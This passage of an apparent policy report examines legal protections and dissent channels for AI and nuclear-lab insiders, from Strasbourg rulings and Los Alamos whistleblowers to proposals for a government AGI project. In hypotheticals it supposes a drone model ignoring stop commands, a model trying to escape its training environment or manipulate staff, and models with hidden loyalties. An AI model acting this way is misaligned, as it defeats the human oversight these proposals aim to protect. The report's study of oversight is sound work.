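6. How severe was the punishment?

The European Court of Human Rights refined this test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' taxes. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 because it thought the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2023). The European Court disagreed by twelve votes to five, as Voorhoof's *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) reports. It held that the test's six criteria have no fixed order or ranking.

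*Halet* helps AI insiders because the public interest can cover lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even information that contributes to a debate about possible harm. But the court gives such information less weight than evidence of a crime. An engineer who reveals that her company hid a failed safety test would have a stronger claim than one who thinks all frontier AI development is reckless.

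The court applied the test to intelligence material in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013). Constantin Bucur monitored phone calls for the Romanian intelligence service and noticed that it was tapping journalists, politicians and businesspeople, often without recording a reason. His superiors reprimanded him for raising this. A member of the parliamentary committee overseeing the service advised him to go public, and in 1996 he released recordings at a press conference, including some of calls involving the family of the journalist Mircea Toma. A Romanian military court gave Bucur a suspended two-year sentence. The Strasbourg court found that Romania had violated his freedom of expression, partly because he had no effective official channel and the Romanian judges had refused to examine whether the secrecy was justified.

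*Bucur* is the best European precedent for a cleared AI engineer who exposes illegal surveillance, but it does not clearly undermine *Shayler*, because Britain can argue that it has official channels for raising concerns. British trial judges must follow *Shayler* unless the Supreme Court or Parliament changes the law. An engineer who lost in Britain could apply to Strasbourg, but that court cannot overturn her conviction. Its judgment might also come too late to matter, since Bucur's came almost 17 years after his press conference.

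### Example: a drone that ignores orders

An engineer at a London AI company works on a Ministry of Defence contract. Tests show that the model steering a drone sometimes fails to stop when commanded. Officials decide to deploy it anyway, and she gives a newspaper the secret test report. No minister has notified her, and no foreign power is involved. The table compares her legal position with that of an engineer in California who leaks the same report from a Pentagon contract.

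| | London | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Official Secrets Act, section 2 | Espionage Act, section 793(d) |
| Maximum prison term per offense | 2 years | 10 years |
| What prosecutors must show about harm | Damage, or likely damage, to listed interests | Potential damage to the US or usefulness to an enemy |
| Public-interest defense | No | No |
| Job protection for this leak | None if the leak was an offense | None |
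| Human rights court | Strasbourg, after the British courts | None with comparable power |

The London engineer is better off mainly because her maximum sentence is lower. The report probably meets the damage test if it reveals how an enemy could confuse the drone. If she tells the newspaper only that the drone failed a safety test, prosecutors would find it harder to prove damage, and she might keep her employment protection. Her case in Strasbourg would be much stronger if she had first reported the failure to the ministry and officials had ignored her.

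Suppose the company has no government work, and the engineer tells a newspaper that its commercial model failed a similar test. She reveals no weights or technical details. In London, employment law could protect her if the failure endangers people and she had already warned her managers. In California, the company could probably dismiss her, because neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects disclosures to the press. In Paris, the directive could protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the AI Act and the authorities had failed to act on her report.

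## What happened to dissenters in the nuclear weapons laboratories?

Dissenters in the US nuclear weapons laboratories have sometimes won compensation, but usually after losing their jobs. Between 2002 and 2014, the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories dismissed Glenn Walp, Steven Doran and Shawn Carpenter after they reported thefts or security breaches, and James Doyle after he published an article that officials later called classified. Walp and Doran settled, Carpenter won a jury verdict, and Doyle lost his complaint. The laboratories are the closest existing model for a classified AI workforce at private companies, because contractors employ the scientists and the government controls the secrets.

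### The Szilard petition

The physicist Leo Szilard worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret Army program that built the atomic bomb. He had helped persuade the US government to start work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he wanted to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on Japanese cities.

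His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war." Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but Szilard did not submit it. He sent copies to colleagues at two other project sites, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he marked secret, he noted that people condemned ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes. He argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence because they risked much less by speaking. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller declined to circulate the petition after talking to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

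Szilard then rewrote the petition to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 co-signers no longer opposed all use of the bomb against Japan. They asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

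The signers could not lawfully take their case to a newspaper, so they sent the petition through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, on July 19. Compton passed it to the Army five days later, and it soon reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reports that Groves had already asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard, whom the FBI was following. Groves's office delivered the petition to the War Department on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was in Europe at the time and appears never to have seen it.

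Faster delivery of the petition might not have changed the President's decision. In June, a panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on a military target. But Groves, who strongly favored using the bomb, controlled the only lawful route to the President and had no deadline for forwarding the petition.

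Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, but the Army told him it was secret. It appears to have stayed classified until 1961. The petition contained no instructions for building a bomb, and the bomb's existence was already public, so secrecy mainly hid that some of the people who built it had objected.

### Who owns and runs the laboratories

After the war, the government continued to have contractors run laboratories that it owned, under what the regulations call management and operating contracts. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Sandia when Carpenter worked there. A physicist at Los Alamos could therefore be a university employee doing secret work on federal property.

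| | Weapons laboratory | Private AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Government owns or leases them | Company or its suppliers own them |
| Results of the work | Government normally owns the data | Company normally owns them, unless a contract provides otherwise |
| Employer | Contractor | Company |
| Security clearances | Energy Department grants them | Most staff need none; the Pentagon handles most others |
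| Main safety regulator | Energy Department | No single regulator |
| Employer's legal costs | Energy Department reimburses many of them | Company pays |

Unlike most private AI research, most of what laboratory staff write easily meets the executive order's condition on ownership and control, because they produce it for the government. Some of it is also Restricted Data, which is classified no matter who owns it.

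The last row of the table shows an advantage the contractor has in a dispute with an employee. The department normally reimburses the contractor's reasonable legal costs, including those of defending a retaliation claim. Federal cost rules generally deny reimbursement if the contractor loses, but a contractor that settles may still recover some of its costs. The employee pays her own lawyer and gets the money back only if she wins or negotiates repayment.

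Unlike most operators of nuclear facilities, the department is also the main safety regulator of its own sites. An employee who reports a hazard there may be criticizing the department that pays her employer and decides whether she keeps her clearance.

### The protections today

The department's main program for protecting contractor employees is Part 708 of its regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*. It bars contractors from retaliating against employees who report much the same kinds of wrongdoing and danger as the general contractor statutes cover. Employees can report to their employer, a department official, a member of Congress or another official responsible for overseeing the site.

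Part 708 also protects some employees who refuse dangerous work. An engineer could refuse to connect an unreliable AI model to equipment that handles explosives if she reasonably feared serious injury. She would have to ask her employer to remove the danger before refusing, and report the danger within 30 days after refusing. The general contractor statutes give AI staff no similarly detailed right to refuse.

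But an employee cannot use Part 708 if she improperly disclosed Restricted Data or other classified information while making her report, even if the report was true and important. The program also covers only retaliation by a contractor, so if the department itself withdraws her clearance, she has to challenge that decision separately.

An employee has 90 days to file a complaint, and the contractor receives a copy with her name on it. If a local official does not dismiss the complaint, the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and holds a hearing before one of its administrative judges. The burdens of proof match those in the general contractor statutes. The judge can order the contractor to reinstate her and pay her lost wages and legal costs. She can appeal within the department, but the Secretary of Energy overturns a decision only in extraordinary circumstances.

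If every stage takes the maximum time the rules normally allow, an employee waits about nine months for a first decision. Under an earlier version of the rules, the Department of Energy (2000) also took nine months to decide a complaint from Jimmie Russell at Los Alamos, who alleged reprisals for reporting security breaches and safety violations.

Congress created a second route for nuclear safety complaints. Section 5851 of title 42 protects employees of many Energy Department contractors who report violations of nuclear safety law. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can sue in federal court if it has not made a final decision within a year. This route is more independent because neither the Labor Department nor the court runs the laboratories. But an AI engineer at Los Alamos could use it only for nuclear safety problems, so it usually would not cover a concern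 about a model's skill at hacking.

Employees can raise technical disputes by filing what the department calls a differing professional opinion. An employee who disagrees with a decision about environmental protection, health or safety, and has failed to resolve it with her managers, can ask for a review by experts who were not involved in the decision. She doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct, which would suit an AI researcher who thinks a safety test was badly designed. The current procedure does not cover disagreements about defense policy or whether a weapon should exist.

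### What auditors found in 2016

*Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), a review by the federal auditor GAO, was highly critical of these protections. GAO examined earlier studies of whether contractor staff felt free to raise concerns, interviewed officials at ten of the department's largest sites, and analyzed 87 complaints filed under Part 708 from fiscal year 2009 through 2014. It chose the sites by budget and included only those with at least one complaint, so the results do not represent every site. The complaints also cannot show how many people stayed silent for fear of retaliation.

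Many contractors rated themselves more favorably than the evidence justified, even though independent reviews had found problems. Only about 5 percent of staff responded to some of the contractors' surveys, and contractor officials told GAO that some employees doubted the surveys were anonymous. Diane LoFaro, a leader of the audit team, criticized the department for letting contractors assess their own openness, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

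GAO also found that employees might struggle to use Part 708 without a lawyer. In one case, officials dismissed a complaint for being too vague. The employee gave more detail on appeal, but the department treated the new details as a different account of events and rejected them.

The department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. It penalized poor protection of secrets much more heavily. In 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons program, accepted $2.8 million from the University of California for failures to protect classified information at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2007). A contractor could reasonably conclude that a leak would cost it more than punishing an employee who complained.

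A contractor allegedly dismissed Sandra Black, who had managed the employee concerns program at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, because she had cooperated with the auditors. POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* quotes another contractor employee as telling the auditors, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them."

### What has changed since

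The department has carried out four of GAO's six recommendations. In January 2017 it clarified that it can fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety. Its enforcement staff now check Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter for cases they might pursue. The department also revised its employee concerns program in 2019, partly to make contractors' programs more independent of their managers.

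GAO recommended regular, independent measurement of whether contractor staff are willing to raise concerns, and it considers that recommendation only partly fulfilled. The department carried out 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal year 2025 and planned to publish lessons from its work on safety surveys in 2026. The department never fully carried out the remaining recommendation, which was to evaluate a trial of the newer general contractor statute. Congress made that statute permanent in December 2016.

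In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made Part 708 expire after a year unless officials extended it. Seven other sets of rules, including those on access to classified information, would have had five years because they protect the department's staff, facilities, materials and information. But the department's procedure for fining contractors over classified information would also have had only one year.

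The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect, because of critical public comments. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), one commenter warned that protections could expire automatically even if the department never held the further consultation it had promised. An identical proposal remained pending, and the department appears not to have finalized it by December. If Part 708 expired, laboratory staff would lose the program designed for them but would still have section 5851 and the general contractor statutes.

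### Walp and Doran

Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, both former police officers, investigated thefts at Los Alamos. Walp headed the laboratory's Office of Security Inquiries. He looked into missing equipment, including computers, and other abuses, according to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos whistleblower gets $930K* (2003). The laboratory dismissed Walp in November 2002, shortly after he and Doran publicly accused it of mismanagement, and dismissed Doran the same year.

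In January 2003, members of the House Energy Committee pressed the University of California's president to rehire the two men. The university agreed the same day and promised them back pay, as *Los Alamos Cops Back on the Beat* (2003) recounts. It was also trying to keep its contract to run the laboratory. But the men did not return to their old jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos Officers to Be Rehired* (2003) reports that they became consultants to the university's president and would not work on laboratory property.

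Doran settled in March for an undisclosed sum and took charge of security for the whole university system, including its three federal laboratories. Walp settled for $930,000 in August, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos whistleblower wins large settlement* (2003). Because of the two men's disclosures, the laboratory's director, his deputy and 16 other senior officials lost their jobs or had to move to other posts, according to CBS News' *Nuke Lab Pays Whistleblower $1M*.

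This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it depended on Walp and Doran being able to describe missing computers and misspent money in public without revealing how a weapon works. An AI engineer who discovered that her managers had hidden a classified test result could not explain her complaint to reporters in the same way, and a committee chair who could not discuss the evidence publicly would have less power to embarrass her employer.

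### Shawn Carpenter

Shawn Carpenter monitored Sandia's computer networks for intruders. While investigating a breach in May 2004, he traced the attackers beyond the laboratory's network and found stolen military documents. He concluded that the intruders belonged to a Chinese hacking group known as Titan Rain. His supervisors refused to let him send the material to federal officials, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2007), but he gave it to the FBI. He also shared information with the Army.

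Sandia fired him in January 2005. It accused him of wrongly sharing confidential information he had gathered in his job, according to Computerwoche's *Reverse hacker describes ordeal*. FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) reports another reason, that he had hacked back against the intruders. An employer has good reason to forbid this, because an analyst who breaks into other people's computers may commit a crime or disrupt an official investigation.

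Carpenter sued in a New Mexico state court and won in February 2007. The Associated Press (2007) reports that the jury awarded him $35,661 for lost pay and benefits, $350,000 for emotional distress and $4.3 million in punitive damages. The jurors found that Sandia had handled his dismissal maliciously, recklessly or in bad faith. It is unclear how much he finally received.

The award shows why an insider's choice of route matters. Under Part 708, Carpenter might have won reinstatement, legal costs and lost pay. The jury valued his lost pay at less than one percent of the award. Part 708 also generally bars employees who pursue a state-law claim over the same facts. Carpenter could go to court partly because he had told the FBI and the Army rather than a newspaper, and the trial could examine his dismissal without publishing the stolen documents.

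The verdict did not make Carpenter's former colleagues feel safe. He told Computerwoche that only two of the several hundred people he had worked with still spoke to him, and that friends at the laboratory believed its counterintelligence staff were tapping their phones. This is only Carpenter's account of Sandia, but fear of surveillance could discourage reporting even if the suspicion was wrong.

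### James Doyle

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked on nuclear security and nonproliferation at Los Alamos for 17 years. In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", which challenged nuclear deterrence and supported President Obama's call for a world without nuclear weapons. Doyle included a disclaimer that the views were his own. He said the laboratory's classification office had approved the article before publication, according to the Associated Press' *Scientists urge rehiring of fired nuke lab worker* (2014).

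Soon after the article appeared, officials declared that parts of it were classified. The laboratory docked Doyle's pay and took away his clearance, according to *Los Alamos, Freedom of Speech, and Nuclear Disaster* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that supported him. The Center for Public Integrity's *Fired Los Alamos nuclear expert files appeal* reports that he spent 18 months trying to reverse the classification decision. The laboratory dismissed him on July 8, 2014.

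Los Alamos described the dismissal as part of a series of layoffs, but Doyle believed the laboratory was punishing him for the article. The timing gives his view some support, since the Daily Beast's *Senior DOE official wants probe into firing of Los Alamos dissident* reports that the dismissal came shortly after journalists had asked the department about its treatment of the article. But timing alone does not disprove the laboratory's explanation, and an employee who has lost his clearance is an easy choice for a layoff.

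The Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected Doyle's whistleblower complaint, and he appealed to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz. His case fit Part 708 poorly because a journal is not one of the recipients it lists, and an argument against deterrence does not normally reveal a violation of law or a specific danger. If the article did contain classified information, the program could also exclude any claim based on it.

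The secrecy rules made it hard for Doyle even to defend himself publicly. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he could not discuss the article, or even name it or the journal, because this might break his nondisclosure agreement, although the article was publicly available in *Survival*.

His supporters did get the attention of senior officials. In September 2014 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, Frank Klotz, asked the department's inspector general to review whether the article or its views had led to his dismissal, according to Physics Today's *Investigation launched to review Los Alamos scientist’s firing* (2014). FAS's *Sen. Markey to DoE* reports that Senator Edward Markey urged the department to finish the review quickly. It is unclear what the review found.

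Doyle's case is the most worrying for AI researchers who try to follow the rules. An engineer with access to classified tests could get approval for an article arguing that frontier models are too dangerous to deploy, then learn after publication that an official disagreed with the reviewer. The 2024 directive bars intelligence agencies from punishing an author for a text they approved, but it might not protect her if she worked at a laboratory or company outside the intelligence community.

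### How far the comparison holds

Frontier AI staff today depend less on the government than weapons scientists do. A weapons designer who loses her clearance has few other places to do the same work, and someone who has spent 17 years at one laboratory may find it especially hard to leave. An AI researcher can usually join another company or a university, at least while most frontier AI work stays unclassified.

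Nuclear laboratories and AI companies also pay their staff differently. Laboratory staff earn salaries and do not own shares in a business whose value depends on a single weapon. An AI researcher may have most of her wealth in her employer's stock, which gives her a financial reason to keep quiet about a failed test before a product launch. But if she has already sold some shares, she may be able to afford a dismissal that would ruin a laboratory technician.

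Weapons laboratories have had decades to write detailed safety rules for nuclear materials and explosives, so an employee can often point to the rule that her managers broke. AI companies have fewer agreed standards for deciding whether a model is safe, so the outcome of a complaint about a test may depend on a scientific dispute. Companies also release new models every few months, so a decision that takes nine months is nearly useless for stopping a dangerous release, though it could still compensate the person who objected.

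Foreign staff would be much more exposed than citizens in a classified AI program. They generally can't hold an ordinary clearance, and many need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Szilard faced a version of this problem in 1942, when he was not yet a citizen. Groves tried to have him interned as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused.

The department's protections might not cover AI staff who join such a program either. Part 708 covers employees of contractors whose work relates directly to activities at a site that the department owns or leases. An engineer whose company sells the department a model for a Los Alamos computer would probably be covered, even if she worked from the company's office, but a colleague who adapted the same model for an Army base would not be. A company that joined the Genesis Mission without selling the department anything might not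 count as a contractor, because the rule defines one as "a seller of goods or services."

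## How do plans for a government-led AGI project treat secrecy and dissent?

Most plans for a government-led AGI project explain how the project would keep secrets but not how its staff could object. Such a project would be run or directed by a state and would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Of the best-known proposals and analyses, only one sets out a formal procedure for dissent. As of December 2026, the US government does not appear to have started such a project.

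### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea wide attention in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." He does not specify whether this means leaving the site, the job or the country.

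In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It left the details to the executive branch. Commissioner Michael Kuiken later told Axios that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025).

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives far more detail. The two brothers, who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for the report and published it with many passages redacted. They think the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project, while private laboratories did the daily work.

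*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. Forethought has since published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), about a project that several governments would run together.

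In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the United States has centralized AGI development and draws on interviews with experts to propose ways to make the project safer. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development.

| Proposal | Owner | Who is cleared | What is secret | Who oversees it | How an employee could object |
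|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Joint venture of companies and government | Heavily vetted core team | Model weights and training methods | Government chain of command; senior officials confirmed by the Senate | No route proposed |
| US-China Commission | Left to the executive branch, but through company contracts | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No route proposed |
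| Harris and Harris | Public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department | Staff who pass a new background check, including some foreigners | Weights, methods and weaknesses in the project's defenses | Officials with direct access to researchers | Whistleblower protections and a duty to report, without a procedure |
| Forethought | Prefers several projects | Not specified | Weights, with broad openness about capabilities and risks | Checks and balances, plus competition | No route proposed |
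| Hastings-Woodhouse | US government | Government staff and contractors | Strategically sensitive information | Civilian board of technical experts | Formal dissent channel and a right to pause training |

Who owns the project would also determine which existing anti-retaliation law covers an employee. Employees would have the weakest protection under an intelligence contract. Such a contract is a serious possibility because Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both want the intelligence agencies closely involved in security.

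### Triggers and pauses

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the fact that the people who work directly with a model will usually notice a danger before the project's leaders do. She would therefore require technical teams to report to the leadership:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter
- whenever a model's "effective compute" grows by a set amount
- whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities

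Effective compute reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it increased sixfold. The reports would go to the board, designated officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.

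Automatic reports have an advantage over whistleblowing, because an engineer who must report a capability does not have to accuse anyone or decide whether the danger is serious enough to report. But they work less well for dangers that nobody thought to list.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to warn the President and other senior officials of urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it. The AI version would also have to accept messages from contractors. She suggests the NSA could run this version too, which would be a weakness if a warning concerned the agency's own use of a model.

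Any technical employee could also stop a training run. Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. She tells a designated senior colleague, who halts the run. While on duty, this colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within an hour, she explains the pause in a report to the compliance and risk teams.
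3. If they find the threat credible, they take it to the board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. If nobody has resolved the problem by then, the board decides whether to resume training.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares letting employees pause work to Toyota's factories, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. A foreign agent could sabotage the project by repeatedly claiming to see a danger, but she accepts that risk because senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour. Employees could instead be allowed only to request a pause, but even a quick review might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

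### The proposed dissent channel

The pause procedure does not suit an engineer with a less urgent disagreement, such as a belief that the project relies on a badly designed safety test. For such cases, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve the dispute, not merely pass the engineer's opinion on to the leadership.

One proposal for a government-led AGI project bases its handling of dissent mainly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, which resembles the one at the weapons laboratories. Three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review each case. In the AGI project, internal auditors could serve on the panel. The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal the decision.

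The surrogate is a good idea, since Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using dissent channels. But anonymity would be hard to preserve in a secret project. If only six people have seen a test result, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. The surrogate and the panel would need access to the same secrets, so the officials who control access could influence who hears the case.

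The channel is also designed for technical questions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding power over whether to train or deploy a model, but to limit that power to technical safety as far as possible. She leaves it to other researchers to address the risk that the project concentrates power. An engineer who thinks a model might escape human control would therefore have a clear way to report it, but one who learns that officials are using a safe model to spy on their political opponents would still depend on an inspector general or Congress.

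### Is a dissenter legally protected?

It is unclear whether whistleblower law protects someone who uses a dissent channel. The Office of Special Counsel has called the question "untested," according to a report by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. An agency's own rules may forbid retaliation, but an employee who relies only on those rules might have no independent body to enforce them.

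Whistleblower laws exclude most disagreements with lawful policy, which are what dissent channels are meant for. A dissenter has a much better claim to protection if her message also reports something those laws cover.

Hastings-Woodhouse supports the watchdog group's proposal that Congress add dissent channels to the Whistleblower Protection Act, and says the contractor statute would need the same change. She also suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard would help with AI dangers whose timing and probability nobody can establish, but it is very broad, because almost any criticism of a powerful model could meet it. It would be easier to defend if it covered only reports to cleared recipients inside the government.

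### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel is the best-known system of this kind in the US government. The department created it in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War and thought their superiors were ignoring them. It lets employees disagree with foreign policy without having to claim that anyone broke a law.

A dissent message at the State Department goes to the Policy Planning Staff, a group of advisers to the Secretary of State, which shares it with senior officials. Under the department's long-standing rules, the staff should normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation, but they don't require anyone to change the policy or to reconsider it in a hearing like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

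The channel's results are difficult to measure because most messages stay confidential. Those that became public suggest it rarely changes policy quickly. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent a message from his staff protesting American silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy and had Blood recalled. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. About a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's 2017 travel ban, and his press secretary said they could "get with the program" or leave.

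The closest parallel to an urgent AI warning came in July 2021, when 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the warning and taken it into account. Kabul fell about a month later. Blinken resisted giving the warning to Congress because he feared this would discourage future dissent, but in 2023 he let some members read a redacted copy.

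Despite these cases, the channel may still be useful, since a message that changed an official's mind might never become public. Some commentators credit a dissent message in the early 1990s with helping to shift American policy on Bosnia. But several famous messages had influence mainly because somebody leaked them. In an AGI project, a dissent message would often be classified, and leaking it could be a crime.

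### The case for tight secrecy

The main reason for secrecy is that a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of years of work almost immediately. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies can barely defend themselves against amateur hackers, let alone Chinese intelligence. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone steal some of the company's most valuable secrets. He said staff had reported the flaws to management, which left them unaddressed for months. The account is anonymous, but if it is accurate, it also shows why employees need somewhere other than management to take a warning.

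Many security specialists agree that AI laboratories face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, reaches this conclusion. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that could profit from its recommendations.

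Better security does not necessarily require a single project. Forethought argues that the government could protect several projects or set strict standards for them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND, a research organization, says the methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some of the most valuable methods to another expert in ten minutes. This is the best argument for monitoring what staff say and to whom, but a much weaker argument against letting them report dangers, because a researcher can usually report that a model failed a test without revealing how to train it.

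Sabotage is another reason for secrecy. A special forces operator told the Harrises that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large AI data center. The center's security lead thought the site would then be down for at least six months. The brothers had good reason to black out the method. They concede that the project would use too much electricity for the government to hide its existence. Officials could therefore keep the details of the project's defenses secret, but they would have less reason to hide its budget, leaders or rules for handling complaints.

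The Harrises' proposals go furthest on foreign infiltration. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly infiltrated all the leading American laboratories, based largely on the accounts of unnamed officials and insiders. They would investigate researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones and laptops. This would make it difficult for an engineer to consult a lawyer or an inspector general without her employer finding out.

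Harris and Harris also suggest an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss staff based on background checks, partly to prevent wrongful termination lawsuits. A manager could abuse this power to dismiss a critic, although anti-retaliation statutes would still apply.

### The case against it

Secrecy can hide safety failures from the people best able to notice them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how secure government facilities divide information between laboratories, so that few people can enter more than one. An AGI project would probably need even stricter security than most of these sites. A researcher who saw a strange result might not know that colleagues in another laboratory had seen the same thing.

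Strict security also slows research. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, staff would often have to wait for permission to run an experiment or use a tool, could not run some experiments, and would have less access to their own latest models. These limits would affect people looking for dangers as well as people making the models more capable.

Supporters of a government project can reply that competition between companies also causes safety failures. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the leaders of a single project could set one threshold for pausing without fearing that a less careful American rival would overtake them. They might still fear a Chinese rival, though, and could use that fear to dismiss an employee's warning.

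The Harrises reply that officials should get their information directly from researchers. They heard dozens of complaints that labs' policy teams filter what the government learns, and one former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to officials. Direct access would solve the problem if a company were hiding a danger from the government, but not if the officials running the project were hiding it.

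Forethought's main objection is that centralization concentrates power. A single project would have no competitors whose experts had the knowledge and incentive to expose its malpractice. Someone could also more easily build a model with secret loyalties, because fewer independent experts could detect them. Employees would then matter more as a check on the project, but its secrecy would make it riskier for them to speak.

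Aschenbrenner thinks leaving superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to private companies is more dangerous than a government project, because a chief executive could then hold military power without any democratic control. To keep a government project in check, he relies on the courts, the Constitution and officials' duty to refuse illegal orders. Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he wants Congress involved this time. Forethought replies that a project could abandon its checks and balances once it became powerful enough, whereas a leader could not remove competitors just by changing policy.

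Aschenbrenner's safeguards depend on judges and members of Congress learning that something is wrong, but he proposes no way for staff to tell them. The omission is surprising because OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. The company reportedly accused him of leaking.

Tight secrecy could also drive away talent. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The pair want to vet and hire foreign experts, partly by expanding the limited authorizations already available to some non-citizens. They also suspect that many of the best researchers would accept remote sites and surveillance because they see their work as a calling. If so, these researchers might also be less willing to risk their place on the project by objecting.

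### The 2026 argument over nationalization

By May 2026, the government had taken few of the steps that Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the laboratories had not merged and that the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create an AGI project. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made debate about nationalization more common.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, warned the technology industry in March that companies would invite nationalization if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. He was not proposing nationalization. Around the same time, Sam Altman wrote that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build AGI, but that nationalization did not seem very likely. He favored a close partnership between governments and companies.

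Others saw the government's pressure on companies as the greater danger. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticized the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an attack on private property. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years against concentrating control of advanced AI in the government.

Karp's and Altman's remarks were about who should control the technology, and Ball's criticism was about a company's right to refuse the government's terms. None of them covered how an individual employee could object.

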